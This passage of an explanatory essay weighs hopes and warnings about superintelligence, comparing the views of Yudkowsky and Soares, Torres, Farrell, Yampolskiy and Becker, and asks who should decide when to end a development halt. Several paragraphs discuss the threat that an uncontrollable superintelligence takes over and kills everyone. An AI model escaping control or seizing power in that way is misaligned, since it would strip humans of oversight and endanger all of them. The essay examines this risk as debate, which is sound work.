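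The views in the left column also differ. People whom Wood calls "successionists" would welcome superintelligent machines as humanity's successors whether or not the machines were conscious. Yudkowsky can also imagine a good universe without ordinary humans, but he and Soares would consider the future worthless if an unconscious machine took over, however intelligent it was.

Some company leaders also describe a less radical future than Torres attributes to them. According to Farrell, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei hopes that AI will cure most forms of cancer and double the human lifespan. People who lived to 160 wouldn't be digital minds spreading through space and might still be recognisably human, though Kass would worry about the effects of living that long.

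### Can someone who wants superintelligence warn against it?

A person can reject everything Yudkowsky hopes for and still accept the central warning of his book. Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but doubts that anyone is close to building one. Torres also relies on Yampolskiy's argument that nobody could keep a constantly changing system safe forever.

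Yudkowsky's hopes may even make his warning more credible. People who would hate a world with superintelligence have a motive to believe it is dangerous, but Yudkowsky wanted to build it for years before he changed his mind. This argument is weaker when the warning comes from a company that is still building AI. As Farrell points out, laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic can use both hope and alarm to claim that they are shaping a better future and preventing a worse one. MIRI, by contrast, asks governments to shut that work down.

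Yudkowsky's failed predictions are a better reason to question his judgement. Torres recalls that he once predicted a singularity in 2021, superintelligence from his own institute by about 2010, and human extinction through nanotechnology by 2010. These failures are good grounds for distrusting his dates, but weaker grounds for dismissing the danger, since other people have reached similar conclusions without sharing his record. Still, Becker's history shows that those who hope for superintelligence and those who fear it often learned about it from the same writers. Their agreement that AI could become enormously powerful is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

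People's hopes for the future matter more when they have to decide whether to end a halt. If researchers reduced the risk of extinction to 5%, someone who thinks nearly all of the future's value depends on superintelligence might accept that risk, while someone who expects a good life without superintelligence might refuse even 1%. Even if both had supported the same treaty for decades, for the same reason, the second person would have good grounds not to want the first to decide when it ends.
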